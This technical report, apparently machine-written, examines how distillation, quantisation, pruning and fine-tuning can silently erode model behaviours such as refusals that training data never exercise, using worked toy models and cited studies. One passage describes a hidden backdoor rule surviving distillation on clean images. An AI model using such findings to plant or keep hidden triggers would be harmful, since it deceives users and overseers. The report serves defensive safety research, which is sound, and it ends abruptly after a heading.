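# Preserving model behaviours that the training data never exercise

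## What has to be preserved, and the operations that put it at risk

Developers rarely leave a large language model as its original training made it. They train a smaller model to imitate it, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, or train it further on new material. Each of these operations relies on a set of data, and each can change the model's behaviour on inputs unlike those data. Developers want to keep some of the behaviours that could change, such as refusing to help with a weapon, but the data may never exercise them.

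Suppose a model reliably refuses a rare kind of dangerous request, such as one for help making a pathogen more contagious. A team wants a cheaper version, so they have the model answer a large set of mathematics and coding questions and train a smaller model on the answers. The smaller model does as well on mathematics and coding tests as the team had hoped, but those tests don't show whether it still refuses the dangerous requests.

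The test scores have no bearing on that, since none of the test questions was a dangerous request. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) report the closest published experiment in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They took small models that had been refusing harmful requests and trained them to imitate larger models on harmless instructions. On most of the safety tests, the small models then complied with harmful requests more often. This result does not settle the team's case, because the training data were general instructions rather than mathematics or code, and the size of the damage depended heavily on how the researchers formatted the prompts.

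### Weights, outputs and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a weight as the strength of one such connection, and training as the repeated adjustment of weights to reduce the model's mistakes. The network takes in text, split into words and pieces of words called tokens, and outputs the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. Software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating until the answer is complete.

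A language model that refuses requests about pathogens does so by giving high probability, after certain prompts, to openings such as "I can't help with that", not by following a rule written in its code. Developers usually instil this behaviour after pre-training, the long first stage of training on very large amounts of text. They do it by fine-tuning, which means training the network further on a smaller and more specific dataset. The same weights that produce the refusal also help produce answers about algebra, so adjusting them to improve those answers can also change the refusal.

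*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) proposed viewing a model's knowledge as the learned mapping from inputs to outputs, rather than as its weights. That view suits this report because two networks with entirely different weights can behave alike, and a slight change to a network's weights can alter its behaviour where it matters. The aim is to preserve some part of the mapping, which this report calls a property. A property consists of a condition and a response, for example, "when a user asks for this kind of help, the model declines."

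### Conditional behaviours and dispositions

Some properties are conditional behaviours, which the model shows only on certain inputs. Examples are the pathogen refusal and switching to a crisis helpline message when a user mentions suicide. A dataset exercises a property when it contains inputs on which the model would show it, so a dataset of only mathematics questions does not exercise the pathogen refusal.

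A disposition, by contrast, is a general tendency that affects many decisions. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, studied the readiness to avoid harm to people even when this hinders the task. They tested it by having the model act as an agent that must choose between advancing an operational goal and avoiding a stated risk of harm. They trained two versions of one model in opposite directions. One version avoided the harmful option in 25% of the harm scenarios and the other in 56%, yet neither differed significantly from the original model on two standard collections of harmful requests. A good refusal score is therefore poor evidence of how a model weighs harm when nobody has asked it for anything forbidden.

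The line between the two is not sharp. One could write out a disposition as a very long list of conditional behaviours, and a refusal may be one expression of a more general caution. The distinction is still useful to anyone choosing data. A cautious model's answers to ordinary questions may carry traces of its caution in what they mention or how they phrase it, whereas a refusal that never happens leaves no refusal in the data. (In subliminal learning, a student model even acquires a trait from teacher-made data whose content has nothing to do with the trait.)

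### Distillation

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model on a set of inputs called the transfer set. In the case above, the transfer set is the collection of mathematics and coding questions.

The teacher's guidance comes in two main forms. Hard labels are the teacher's chosen outputs, which for a language model means the text it wrote; the student learns to give each successive token of that text a high probability. This requires nothing but the text, so it works even when the teacher sits behind a commercial interface that hides its probabilities. Soft labels are those probabilities, over all possible outputs. Hinton and colleagues gave the example of an image classifier that looks at a picture of a BMW. The classifier may give only a tiny probability to "garbage truck", but that is still many times what it gives to "carrot", and such ratios tell the student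 a good deal about how the teacher generalises. Because many of the informative probabilities lie close to zero, Hinton and colleagues divided the network's raw scores z by a temperature T before turning them into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution and gives small probabilities more weight. The student trains at the same temperature, then runs at T = 1 in use.

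To match soft labels, the training procedure needs a measure of how far the student's distribution q is from the teacher's distribution p. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log (p(a) / q(a)), summed over all tokens a. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as q gives too little probability to tokens that are likely under p. This version, with the teacher first, is called "forward" KL, and it penalises the student for missing things the teacher might write. "Reverse" KL puts the student first and penalises it for writing things the teacher would hardly ever write.

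Many recipes combine several signals. Budathoki and colleagues, for example, gave equal weight to their dataset's reference answers and forward KL from the teacher.

Both kinds of label have a weakness when the student learns only from text that someone else wrote. In use, a student continues from its own words, and one odd step can take it to a point that its training never covered. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the text while the teacher only scores it, token by token. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, fit these variants into a common framework, which in simplified form is

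loss = average over s drawn from d of D(teacher's distribution at s, student's distribution at s)

Here s is a prompt together with the answer so far, d is the distribution of such states during training, and D is a measure of disagreement such as KL divergence. Richer labels make the comparison at each s more precise. Having the student write the answers changes only the part of each state after the prompt, because the team still chooses the prompts. If all the prompts are about mathematics and code, no variant trains the student to agree with the teacher about pathogens.

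### Compression

Compression aims to reduce the memory and compute a finished model needs, without further training. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 16. Pruning removes individual weights, or larger parts such as whole rows of a weight matrix. Both inevitably introduce some error, and most methods estimate which errors matter by running a small sample of text, called the calibration data, through the network and measuring which parts respond.

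In *Frequency Matters*, Monaco, Cunegatti and colleagues (2026) describe what several widely used methods compute from the calibration text. W denotes a layer's weights, and X denotes the signals that reach the layer when the model processes that text.

- GPTQ, a quantisation method, looks for low-precision weights Ŵ that keep ‖WX − Ŵ X‖² small, so that the layer's output on the calibration text changes as little as possible.
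- AWQ, also for quantisation, rescales the weights that meet strong signals in order to protect them.
- Wanda, a pruning method, scores each weight by its size times the strength of the signal it meets, |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖, and the weights with the lowest scores go.

In all three, a weight's importance depends on X. A weight that matters mainly for dangerous requests may look dispensable if the calibration text contains none. The sample is also small. *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens in most of its experiments, or roughly 260,000 tokens in all. For general-purpose calibration, it draws these sequences from web text and similar collections. Such a sample is unlikely to contain many refusals, let alone many of one rare kind.

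Compression does not necessarily destroy such behaviours. The weights that produce a refusal may also be used for common tasks, in which case calibration text that covers those tasks protects those weights even if it contains no refusals.

### Continued training

Further training, unlike compression, is meant to change how the model behaves. Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of prompts and desired answers, and raises the probability of each answer token by token. The objective is the same as in distillation from hard labels, except that the answers may come from people or any other source. The training data include answers to dangerous requests only if someone adds them.

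Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs. The developer supplies prompts and a source of reward, such as human preferences or an automatic check that a mathematical answer is correct, and training makes well-rewarded outputs more likely and penalised ones less likely. If the prompts are all mathematics problems and the reward is for correctness, training neither rewards nor penalises refusing dangerous requests, because the prompts contain none. Developers often add a penalty on the KL divergence between the model's outputs and those of a fixed earlier copy, called the reference, but this penalty also applies only to the prompts used in training. The loss of earlier abilities or behaviours when a network trains on something new is called catastrophic forgetting.

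Much fine-tuning today leaves the original weights unchanged. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes each chosen weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so that the layer computes W₀x + BAx for an input x. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, this cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that the method matches full fine-tuning in most post-training when set up carefully.

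A model's behaviour can change even when its original weights are frozen, because the add-on contributes to the output for every input x, including dangerous requests that were absent from the data used to train B and A. Freezing does guarantee that removing the add-on restores the original model.

### Acquiring a property and keeping one

The question "Does it still refuse?" can be about whether a student acquires a property of its teacher or whether a model keeps a property of its own, and discussions of distillation often conflate the two. Compression and continued training raise only the second question, because they produce a new version of the same model. Distillation can raise either or both, depending on how the student is initialised.

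If the team's smaller model came straight from pre-training and had never learned to refuse, it has no refusals to preserve, and any it shows after distillation must come from the teacher's answers about mathematics and code. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) asks whether a medical model can inherit alignment from a teacher's harmless answers if it never sees a refusal. If the smaller model was instead a finished chatbot with refusals of its own, like the students Budathoki and colleagues used, then whether it refuses or complies after distillation may not be due to the teacher. To find out, one has to test the student before distillation as well as after.

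Researchers disagree about what distillation transfers from teacher to student. *DART* (2026) found that a student picked up its teacher's reasoning without the constraints that kept the teacher's outputs safe, and hypothesises that distillation may transfer explicit task knowledge but lose implicit behavioural constraints. This cannot hold in every case, because some implicit traits do transfer. The student models in Tang and Yen's study generally moved towards their teacher's attitude to harm after training only on answers to science and reasoning questions, although their refusal scores followed no consistent pattern by teacher.

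### What can happen to a property, and why the scores miss it

Any of these operations may leave a property intact, weaken it, remove it or replace it with something else. A model with weakened refusals might refuse seven times in ten where it used to refuse every time. Replacement is easy to misread. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes models that were fine-tuned on tasks with one-character or one-word answers and then answered safety questions in much the same way. An automatic judge marked many of these incoherent replies as unsafe, although the models had lost their refusals without becoming helpful to criminals. Replacement can also make a model refuse more often. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, includes a category for over-refusal, where a compressed model refuses more than the original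 while the quality of its answers drops.

A silent loss is one that routine quality measures do not reveal. In nine of 45 compressed models in Kadadekar's study, text quality stayed within two percentage points of the original or improved, while the rate of refusing harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. According to *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (Shubham, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), distillation can produce the same kind of mismatch, in which a student matches its teacher on perplexity or task accuracy but differs substantially in truthfulness and ethical judgement.

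Perplexity is the most common of these routine measures. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the actual next token in some body of text, and lower is better. Task accuracy is the share of test questions answered correctly. Both are averages over a chosen set of inputs, and they miss lost behaviours in large part because those inputs rarely exercise them. If one test item in 10,000 exercises the refusal, losing it completely changes the average accuracy by at most a hundredth of a percentage point, and usually no item exercises it. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) examined the effects of storing a model's working memory of the conversation with fewer bits. It found that perplexity on encyclopedia text was close to normal at settings where the alignment of most of the models had already collapsed.

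Averages also hide changes on the inputs they do cover, because gains offset losses. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) observed that compressed models with nearly unchanged accuracy had changed many right answers to wrong ones and about as many wrong answers to right ones. Perplexity has the same problem, because a lower probability on one token can cancel a higher one elsewhere. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed model and its original on a given task. Accuracy was identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right.

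Dutta and colleagues therefore recommend measures of distance from the original model, such as KL divergence or the share of answers that flipped between right and wrong, alongside measures of capability. Distance measures reveal changes that cancel out in an accuracy score, but only on the inputs tested. Two models can agree token for token on every mathematics question in the test and still differ on a question about a pathogen.

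## Working out what a dataset constrains

Before distilling, compressing or retraining a model, a team can estimate which behaviours its data will constrain. It must first define each behaviour precisely enough to look for it in the data.

Such a statement needs a required rate as well as a condition and a response, as in "When a user asks for help making a pathogen more contagious, the model declines in at least 99% of sampled answers." The rate matters because the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and compliance on the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models given the same prompt repeatedly had a mean flip rate between the two of 19.4% at a sampling temperature of 1. The rate was still 7.8% at temperature 0, where the software is supposed to take the most probable token every time. A team that writes "always declines" may therefore be setting a standard that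 the original model never met, so it should measure the original's rate before choosing a target.

### Counting the examples

The next step is to estimate how many examples in the dataset meet the condition. If a fraction p of the source material meets it and the dataset holds N independent draws from that source, the expected number is Np. The chance that the dataset contains none is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−Np)

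If a condition is met on average once in 50,000 examples, a dataset of 100,000 will contain two such examples on average, but it has a chance of e⁻², or about 13.5%, of containing none and so nothing on the behaviour. Reducing that chance below 5% takes about 150,000 examples, and below 1% about 230,000. At the same rate, a calibration sample of 128 sequences, the size that He and colleagues mostly used, has a 99.7% chance of containing none.

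The value of p is easy to get wrong because it has to describe the dataset, not the model's users. Even if one user message in 50,000 concerns pathogens, p is practically zero for a collection of mathematics questions, and adding more of them will not help. The draws may also depend on one another. Suppose someone built the 100,000 examples by writing ten paraphrases of each of 10,000 prompts. The expected number of pathogen examples is still two, but they would come in groups of ten, and the chance of having none rises to about 82%.

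Reading a random sample is weak evidence that a dataset contains no matching cases. If 1,000 sampled examples include none, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000 at 95% confidence, which would be 300 cases in the full dataset of 100,000. An automatic classifier can search every example, but if it wrongly flags one in 1,000 ordinary examples, it will return about 100 false alarms along with the two real cases, so someone has to read what it flags.

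Anyone checking a dataset should read the responses too, because an example can meet a behaviour's condition and show a different response. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences from an artificial grammar, then continued training on sequences that used only some of its rules. Although nothing in the training penalised the omitted rules, in one set of runs their share of the models' output quickly fell from about half to nearly zero. In those runs, every symbol after which an omitted rule could have applied still appeared in the data, but was always followed by something else. Next-token probabilities sum to one, so raising the probability of the options that appeared lowered the probability of those that didn't.

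Searching only for refusals would not distinguish a dataset with no dangerous requests from one in which a model had answered every dangerous request helpfully. The search would return zero in both cases, but only the second dataset trains the model to comply.

### Three ways data can bear on a property

A dataset's support is the set of inputs that it can contain with more than negligible probability. When the condition lies inside the support, the data exercise the property, and a student can learn the response from examples of it. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave image classifiers a hidden rule, under which any image with a certain pattern received a fixed answer, and then distilled the classifiers on unmodified images. With one artificial pattern that never occurred in those images, the teacher followed the rule 99.1% of the time and the student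 0.1%, about what guessing among a thousand classes would give. When the researchers instead chose patterns that ordinary images already contained, the students followed the rule 95% to 99% of the time. The rule also survived distillation on photographs from another collection, so the transfer set did not have to match the teacher's training data. A language model's refusals may be less cleanly separated from the rest of its behaviour than a rule deliberately planted in an image classifier.

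Data that never meet the condition can still contain information about the property, through the teacher's answers to other inputs. Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, proved this for linear classifiers, which multiply each input number by a weight and add up the results. A student trained on soft labels recovers the teacher's weights exactly if it has at least as many randomly drawn examples as there are input numbers. It then agrees with the teacher on every input, including kinds it has never seen.

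Suppose a teacher with weights (2, 3) outputs 2x₁ + 3x₂, and a student trains only on the teacher's outputs for the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), which are 2 and 2.3. Only one pair of weights fits both outputs, so a student that matches them will output 3 on (0, 1), an input absent from its training data. If the labels recorded only whether each output was positive, they would be identical and would no longer determine the second weight.

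Even exact labels carry only a weak signal about the second weight. An error of 0.05 in one output would throw that weight off by 0.5, and gradient descent would correct the student about 400 times more slowly in the weakly covered direction than in the main one. In the best-known example with a real network, Hinton and colleagues trained a student that recognised a digit missing from its transfer set.

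Data can also change a property of which they carry no trace, by changing weights that the property shares with other behaviour. Ren and Sutherland derived a formula for this in 2024, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies to the first token of a language model's answer. After one small training step on an example x with desired answer y, the prediction for some other input x′ changes by approximately

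Δ log π(· | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

Here π is the model's distribution over tokens and η is the learning rate. G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's raw scores on the training example, and it is zero if the model already gives exactly the desired probabilities. A converts changes in raw scores at x′ into changes in log-probability. K compares how the scores at x and at x′ respond to each weight, and when K is zero, the step doesn't change the model's predictions at x′. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes K as the similarity of two inputs in the model's gradient space and finds it fairly stable during training in an experiment on handwritten digits.

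This similarity depends on the weights, so two prompts on unrelated subjects can still have a large K. *SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) uses "entanglement" for the harmful case, where some other behaviour is sensitive, as measured by Fisher information, to the weight changes that most improve the new task. Without entanglement, a team can make large improvements on the new task with little effect on the other behaviour.

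### A model with two weights

The linear model with weights (2, 3) is small enough to work through each operation by hand. Let every ordinary input be (1, 0), which gives an output of 2. The rare input is (0, 1), and the property to preserve is its correct output of 3. The table shows what happens when each operation uses only ordinary inputs.

| Operation | Final weights | Ordinary output | Rare output |
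|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | (2, 3) | 2 | 3 |
| Distil into a fresh student that starts at (0, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Train the original further, towards output 5 | (5, 3) | 5 | 3 |
| Compress the original by deleting the second weight | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 |

With a squared-error loss, the gradient is a multiple of the input, so training on (1, 0) changes only the first weight and leaves the second where it started. A fresh student whose second weight starts at zero therefore never learns the original's value, while the original keeps that value during further training.

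Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, give the general rule for a linear student:

final weights = w₀ + P(w* − w₀)

The student starts at w₀, the teacher's weights are w*, and P keeps only the part of the gap between them that lies in directions the training inputs cover. Phuong and Lampert's result is the special case w₀ = 0. In every direction the data don't cover, the final model matches the starting model. A student that began at (0, 1) would end at (2, 1), so its rare output would stay at its original 1 rather than becoming the teacher's 3 or zero. Data that fail to give one student a property can therefore leave it intact in a student that already has it.

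Compression has no gradient, so nothing favours keeping the weights at their starting values. Changing the second weight leaves the error on ordinary inputs at zero, so a method that uses only those inputs may delete it without increasing the measured error. Wanda would give it a pruning score of 3 × 0 = 0, even though it is the larger of the two weights. A method that ignored the data and removed the smallest weight would have kept it, but would have ruined the ordinary output by removing the first weight.

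### Why untouched outputs move in real networks

The table makes further training look safe, but that safety depends on the model having only one layer. Put the same function into a network with two:

output = v(B · x), with v = 1 and B = (2, 3)

B turns the input into an internal feature, and v scales that feature to give the output. The network starts with exactly the same outputs as before, 2 and 3. Now train it towards 5 on the ordinary input, using gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. With B₁ and B₂ for the two entries of B, and with a constant factor dropped, the weights change at these rates:

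dv/dt = (5 − vB₁)B₁

dB₁/dt = (5 − vB₁)v

dB₂/dt = 0

From the first two lines, v² and B₁² grow at the same rate, so v² − B₁² keeps its starting value of 1 − 4 = −3. Training stops when vB₁ = 5. Solving these two equations gives v = 1.93 and B = (2.59, 3). The rare output is now 1.93 × 3 = 5.79, up from 3, although no training example exercised it. B₂ did not change, so the increase came from v, which both inputs use.

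Computing K reveals this before training begins. For the one-layer model, K is x′ · x, which is zero for these two inputs. For the two-layer network, K is (B · x′)(B · x) + v²(x′ · x), which is 6 between the rare and the ordinary input and 5 between the ordinary input and itself. The rare output therefore rises faster at the start of training than the output that training targets.

Whether such a shift destroys the property depends on the response and the required rate. Suppose the model refuses whenever its output exceeds 2. Training towards 5 on the ordinary input strengthens the refusal on the rare input. Training towards 1 on the same ordinary input would lower the rare output to 1.65, and the model would no longer refuse. Both runs use the same inputs and neither includes the rare case, so counting examples could not distinguish them.

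Starting with K at zero doesn't guarantee that the rare output will stay the same either. If B starts at (0, 3), the ordinary output is 0, the rare output is 3, and K is zero. The first movement of the weights then has no effect on the rare output. But v starts to grow as soon as B₁ leaves zero, and by the time the ordinary output reaches 5, the rare output has risen to 7.05.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that language models lose refusals in this way. On their account, a behaviour such as refusal is sensitive to a small number of directions in weight space. Harmless fine-tuning may start at right angles to those directions and still curve into them, because the gradient changes as the weights move. If the gradient overlaps with the sensitive directions from the start, the damage grows with the square of training time t. If it only curves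 into them, they derive that the damage grows at least as fast as t⁴ early in training, so the behaviour would seem almost unchanged for a while and then fail suddenly. In the example with B = (0, 3), the rare output likewise moves in proportion to t² at first, so its squared error grows as t⁴.

Their experiments support part of this. They fully fine-tuned two models, of 1.7 and 3 billion weights, on seven datasets, and measured how far each weight change overlapped with the sensitive directions. With one exception, the overlap was larger for the datasets that did more damage. The relationship was no longer clear when they used LoRA. They did not measure the curving, which requires too much computation at this scale, so the t⁴ law is derived from assumptions and has not been observed in these models. The degradation that the paper calls inevitable is so only where the assumed coupling between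 the new task and the sensitive directions exists.

### Feature distortion

An earlier result on image models is better evidence that this mechanism matters in practice. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) analysed the same kind of two-layer linear network, with a feature extractor B and a final layer v called the head. They compared full fine-tuning, which trains both B and v, with linear probing, which trains only v.

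Full fine-tuning changes B only in directions that the training inputs cover, while the head adjusts to the changed features. On inputs in other directions, the features stay the same and no longer match the new head. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. They proved that when the pre-trained features are good and the head starts out wrong, full fine-tuning has some error outside the training directions throughout training, so stopping early does not avoid it.

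The researchers then compared full fine-tuning with linear probing on ten tests in which the evaluation images differed from the training images, for example photographs after training on sketches. Full fine-tuning had higher average accuracy on images like the training set (85.1% against 82.9%) but lower accuracy on the shifted images (59.3% against 66.2%). It still trailed, at 61.3% against 67.1%, when they used the shifted test images to choose the best stopping point for each method. Full fine-tuning did better on the two tests whose images closely resembled the training set, and when the researchers started from a model with poorer features. Both exceptions are consistent with the theory.

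A measurement on an animal dataset fits the theory less closely. Full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. The theory predicts that the features of familiar images will move more. But in the linear model, features at right angles to the training data do not move at all, whereas the features of unfamiliar images moved almost as much as those of familiar ones, evidently because real images are far from being at right angles to one another.

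Kumar and colleagues' goal also differed from that of someone who wants to keep a refusal, because they wanted the model to do the new task well on unfamiliar inputs. In the two-layer example, linear probing would freeze B at (2, 3) and raise v to 2.5, giving a rare output of 7.5. If the right answer on the rare input is always one and a half times the ordinary one, as it was in the original model, then 7.5 is correct and the 5.79 from full fine-tuning is too low. If the rare output should stay at 3, freezing the features does more harm than training everything.

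The remedy was to train the head alone first and then the whole network. This gave the best average accuracy on both kinds of image, 85.7% and 68.9%, and on the animal dataset it moved the features roughly one-twentieth as far as ordinary fine-tuning did. It works because a head that already fits the task needs little further change. A chatbot in further training already has a trained output layer, so this source of distortion may be smaller there. But in a chatbot too, layers trained together can change outputs on inputs that no example covers.

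### Many models fit the same data

In the one-layer example, a model with weights (2, a) is perfect on the ordinary inputs for any value of a. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same distribution as the training data. Which model it returns then depends on choices that nobody made with the property in mind, such as the starting weights.

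One illustration is a simple epidemic model with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that difference. Two pairs of values for β and D can fit those data equally well and still give forecast peaks orders of magnitude apart.

They found the same thing in large networks. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. On the standard test, the classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a classifier's score on the standard test gave almost no indication of its score on the pixelated images.

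They also trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation between each model's gender associations for professions and the real share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites a case involving refusals. In that case, branches of one pre-training run that differed only in their final data refused alike after supervised fine-tuning but differently after identical post-training.

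A team that repeats the recipe with another seed has to test again, because testing one trained model does not establish that the recipe preserves the property.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a real conflict, in which the best score on the training task requires the wrong behaviour elsewhere. With underspecification, a model with the right behaviour ties for the best score, so requiring that behaviour need not reduce quality. In the one-layer example, adding the input (0, 1) with output 3 to the fresh student's data is enough to give the student the weights (2, 3), and its ordinary output is still 2.

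### What the toy models leave out

The rare input in these examples is orthogonal to the ordinary one, but real prompts overlap more. A request about pathogens shares grammar, common words and chat formatting with a request about algebra, so K between them is unlikely to be exactly zero, and its sign and size are hard to guess from reading the prompts.

The formula with K also describes one small step, so applying it to a whole training run requires assuming that K stays constant. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that this holds for language models when a penalty keeps the weights close to their pre-trained values. Without such a penalty, it is a hypothesis. In the two-layer network, fixing K at its starting value gives a forecast of 6.6 for the rare output, compared with a true value of 5.79. For the version that starts with B = (0, 3), the forecast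 is no change, but the output actually rises from 3 to 7.05.

In the linear model, an unexercised weight never changes. In practice, many training setups include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and training does not restore a weight that no example exercises. A short fine-tuning run may shrink such a weight by only about 1%, but a long one can shrink it much more. Training on small random batches also adds noise that accumulates. Luo and colleagues attribute the slow loss of their models' internal representations to this noise. They found that weight decay made this loss happen sooner, while pulling the weights towards their pre-trained values delayed or prevented it.

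The student's size also matters. Dang and colleagues extend their formula to a student with too little capacity. Such a student recovers only the part of the gap that it can represent, even if the data cover the whole gap.

The toy models also reduce a behaviour to a single output, so they can't show whether a model that has stopped doing something is still able to do it. When Luo and colleagues' models had almost stopped producing the omitted rules, they could still interpret those rules in a given text and use them to predict what came next. That ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training. In a real network, a zero in the last column of the table might therefore mean either that the behaviour is suppressed and fairly easy to restore, or that the weights no longer encode it.

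## Distilling behaviours that appear only on certain inputs

In 2015, when they introduced the term "distillation", Hinton and colleagues used handwritten digits to test whether a student can learn a response that no example in its transfer set requires. Their teacher, a network with two hidden layers of 1,200 units each, trained on 60,000 images and misclassified 67 of the 10,000 test images. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained without the teacher and 74 when it also learned to match the teacher's soft labels.

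They then removed every 3 from the transfer set and distilled again. The student made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test, so it read 87% of the threes correctly without training on any. Most of its errors occurred because its bias for 3, the constant added to that digit's score, was much too low. Raising this bias by 3.5 cut the total to 109 errors, only 14 of them on threes, although errors on the other digits rose from 73 to 95. When the researchers kept only the 7s and 8s in the transfer set, the student got 47.3% of the test wrong. Lowering its biases for 7 and 8 by 7.6 reduced that to 13.2%.

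Hinton and colleagues chose both corrections to give the best test score, which required labelled examples of the missing digits. The first student had learned what a 3 looks like but not how readily to predict one, and nothing in its transfer set would have revealed the problem.

### How soft labels describe a missing class

Some handwritten 2s look slightly like a 3 and others slightly like a 7. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, the teacher gives one 2 a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and gives another 2 the reverse. The temperature of 20 used for the digit student in effect takes the twentieth root of each probability, then rescales the results to sum to 1. For the first image, the 3 then gets 0.50 times the weight of the 2, and the 7 gets 0.35 times. These figures swap for the second image, and the difference is large enough to train on.

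For each image, training moves the student's raw score for 3 in proportion to p₃ − q₃, the teacher's probability for 3 minus the student's. With soft labels, p₃ is higher for an 8 with a faint left side than for a plain 1, so the student learns which strokes count towards a 3. Hard labels set p₃ to zero for every image in a transfer set without threes. Every step then lowers the score for 3, so the student learns never to answer 3.

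The information about such a behaviour has to come from the teacher, because making the labels soft does not supply it. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) examined whether students classify an image the same way when its colours change. Students acquired some of this consistency from a teacher that had it, but improved only marginally when trained on soft labels generated from the correct answers without a teacher.

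The digit result does not carry over easily to harder images. In *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, Nayak, Mopuri and Chakraborty (2020) repeatedly distilled a ten-class classifier of small photographs, using about 10,000 images each time but varying how many classes they came from. The student scored 71.2% on the full test with images from all ten classes, 58.9% with eight classes, 34.5% with four and 19.6% with two. A student that never recognised a missing class could score up to 80% with eight classes, 40% with four and 20% with two, so these scores are consistent with the students learning nothing about the missing classes. However, they are overall scores without bias correction, and the students may have learned more than the scores show.

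The best temperature can also depend on the student's size. When Hinton and colleagues shrank their student to 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked better than higher ones. They took this to suggest that a student too small to capture everything does better if it ignores the teacher's very low scores. But a missing response may be detectable only in those scores.

### Facts the student never saw

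A 3 shares strokes with an 8, so labels for other digits carry some information about threes. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) removed that connection by training teachers on random inputs with randomly assigned classes, which a teacher can get right only by memorising them. They then trained a student on a teacher's soft labels for some of the memorised examples and tested it on the rest.

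In one test, the teacher, a 2019 language model called GPT-2, memorised 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each paired with one of 1,000 classes. The student was also a pre-trained GPT-2. After training on 20%, 50% or 80% of the sequences, it correctly classified 21%, 52% and 65% of the rest, respectively, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

One fact can leak through the labels of others because the teacher stores all of them in the same weights. Each soft label is a measurement of those weights, and enough measurements determine them. For a linear teacher with d input numbers and two classes, Behrens and Zdeborová found that the student recovers the weights once it has the teacher's raw scores on about d examples, which matches Phuong and Lampert's result. The teacher can memorise up to about 2d random examples, so it can store more facts than the student needs to recover the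 weights. In one setting with 1,600 input numbers and about 2,000 facts, a student trained on four-fifths of the facts got at least 99% of the remaining fifth right. With fewer examples, the held-out facts leaked only partially.

The leak also depended heavily on temperature. In another experiment, small transformers learned to add numbers modulo 113, and the researchers stopped training some teachers after they had memorised their training sums but before they had learned the rule. At a temperature of 10, and with enough of the teacher's sums to train on, students of these teachers recovered all the memorised sums held back from them. They did no better than the teacher on sums it had never learned. At a temperature of 0.1, where soft labels are almost hard, the students' results no longer depended on the teacher.

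Behrens and Zdeborová repeated the missing-class test on a network that had memorised random examples in 100 classes. Removing all inputs of one class from the transfer set barely reduced the student's accuracy on held-out examples of that class. Keeping those inputs but deleting the class's entry from every other example's label reduced accuracy far more, though only on that class. Where the student would otherwise have matched the teacher completely, deleting just the smallest of the 100 entries in each label clearly reduced its accuracy.

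This matters for language models because many recipes keep only the most probable tokens, since a label over the whole vocabulary is large. On an algebra question, the opening words of a refusal would rank far down the list, so truncation would discard any information they carry. Behrens and Zdeborová suspect that truncation blocks the leak in general. Their experiments used synthetic data and mostly students with the same architecture as the teacher, and their GPT-2 students never recovered everything. A team distilling a chatbot with billions of weights, often from sampled text alone, is probably much further from the point where the labels determine the teacher.

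### Transfer sets unrelated to the task

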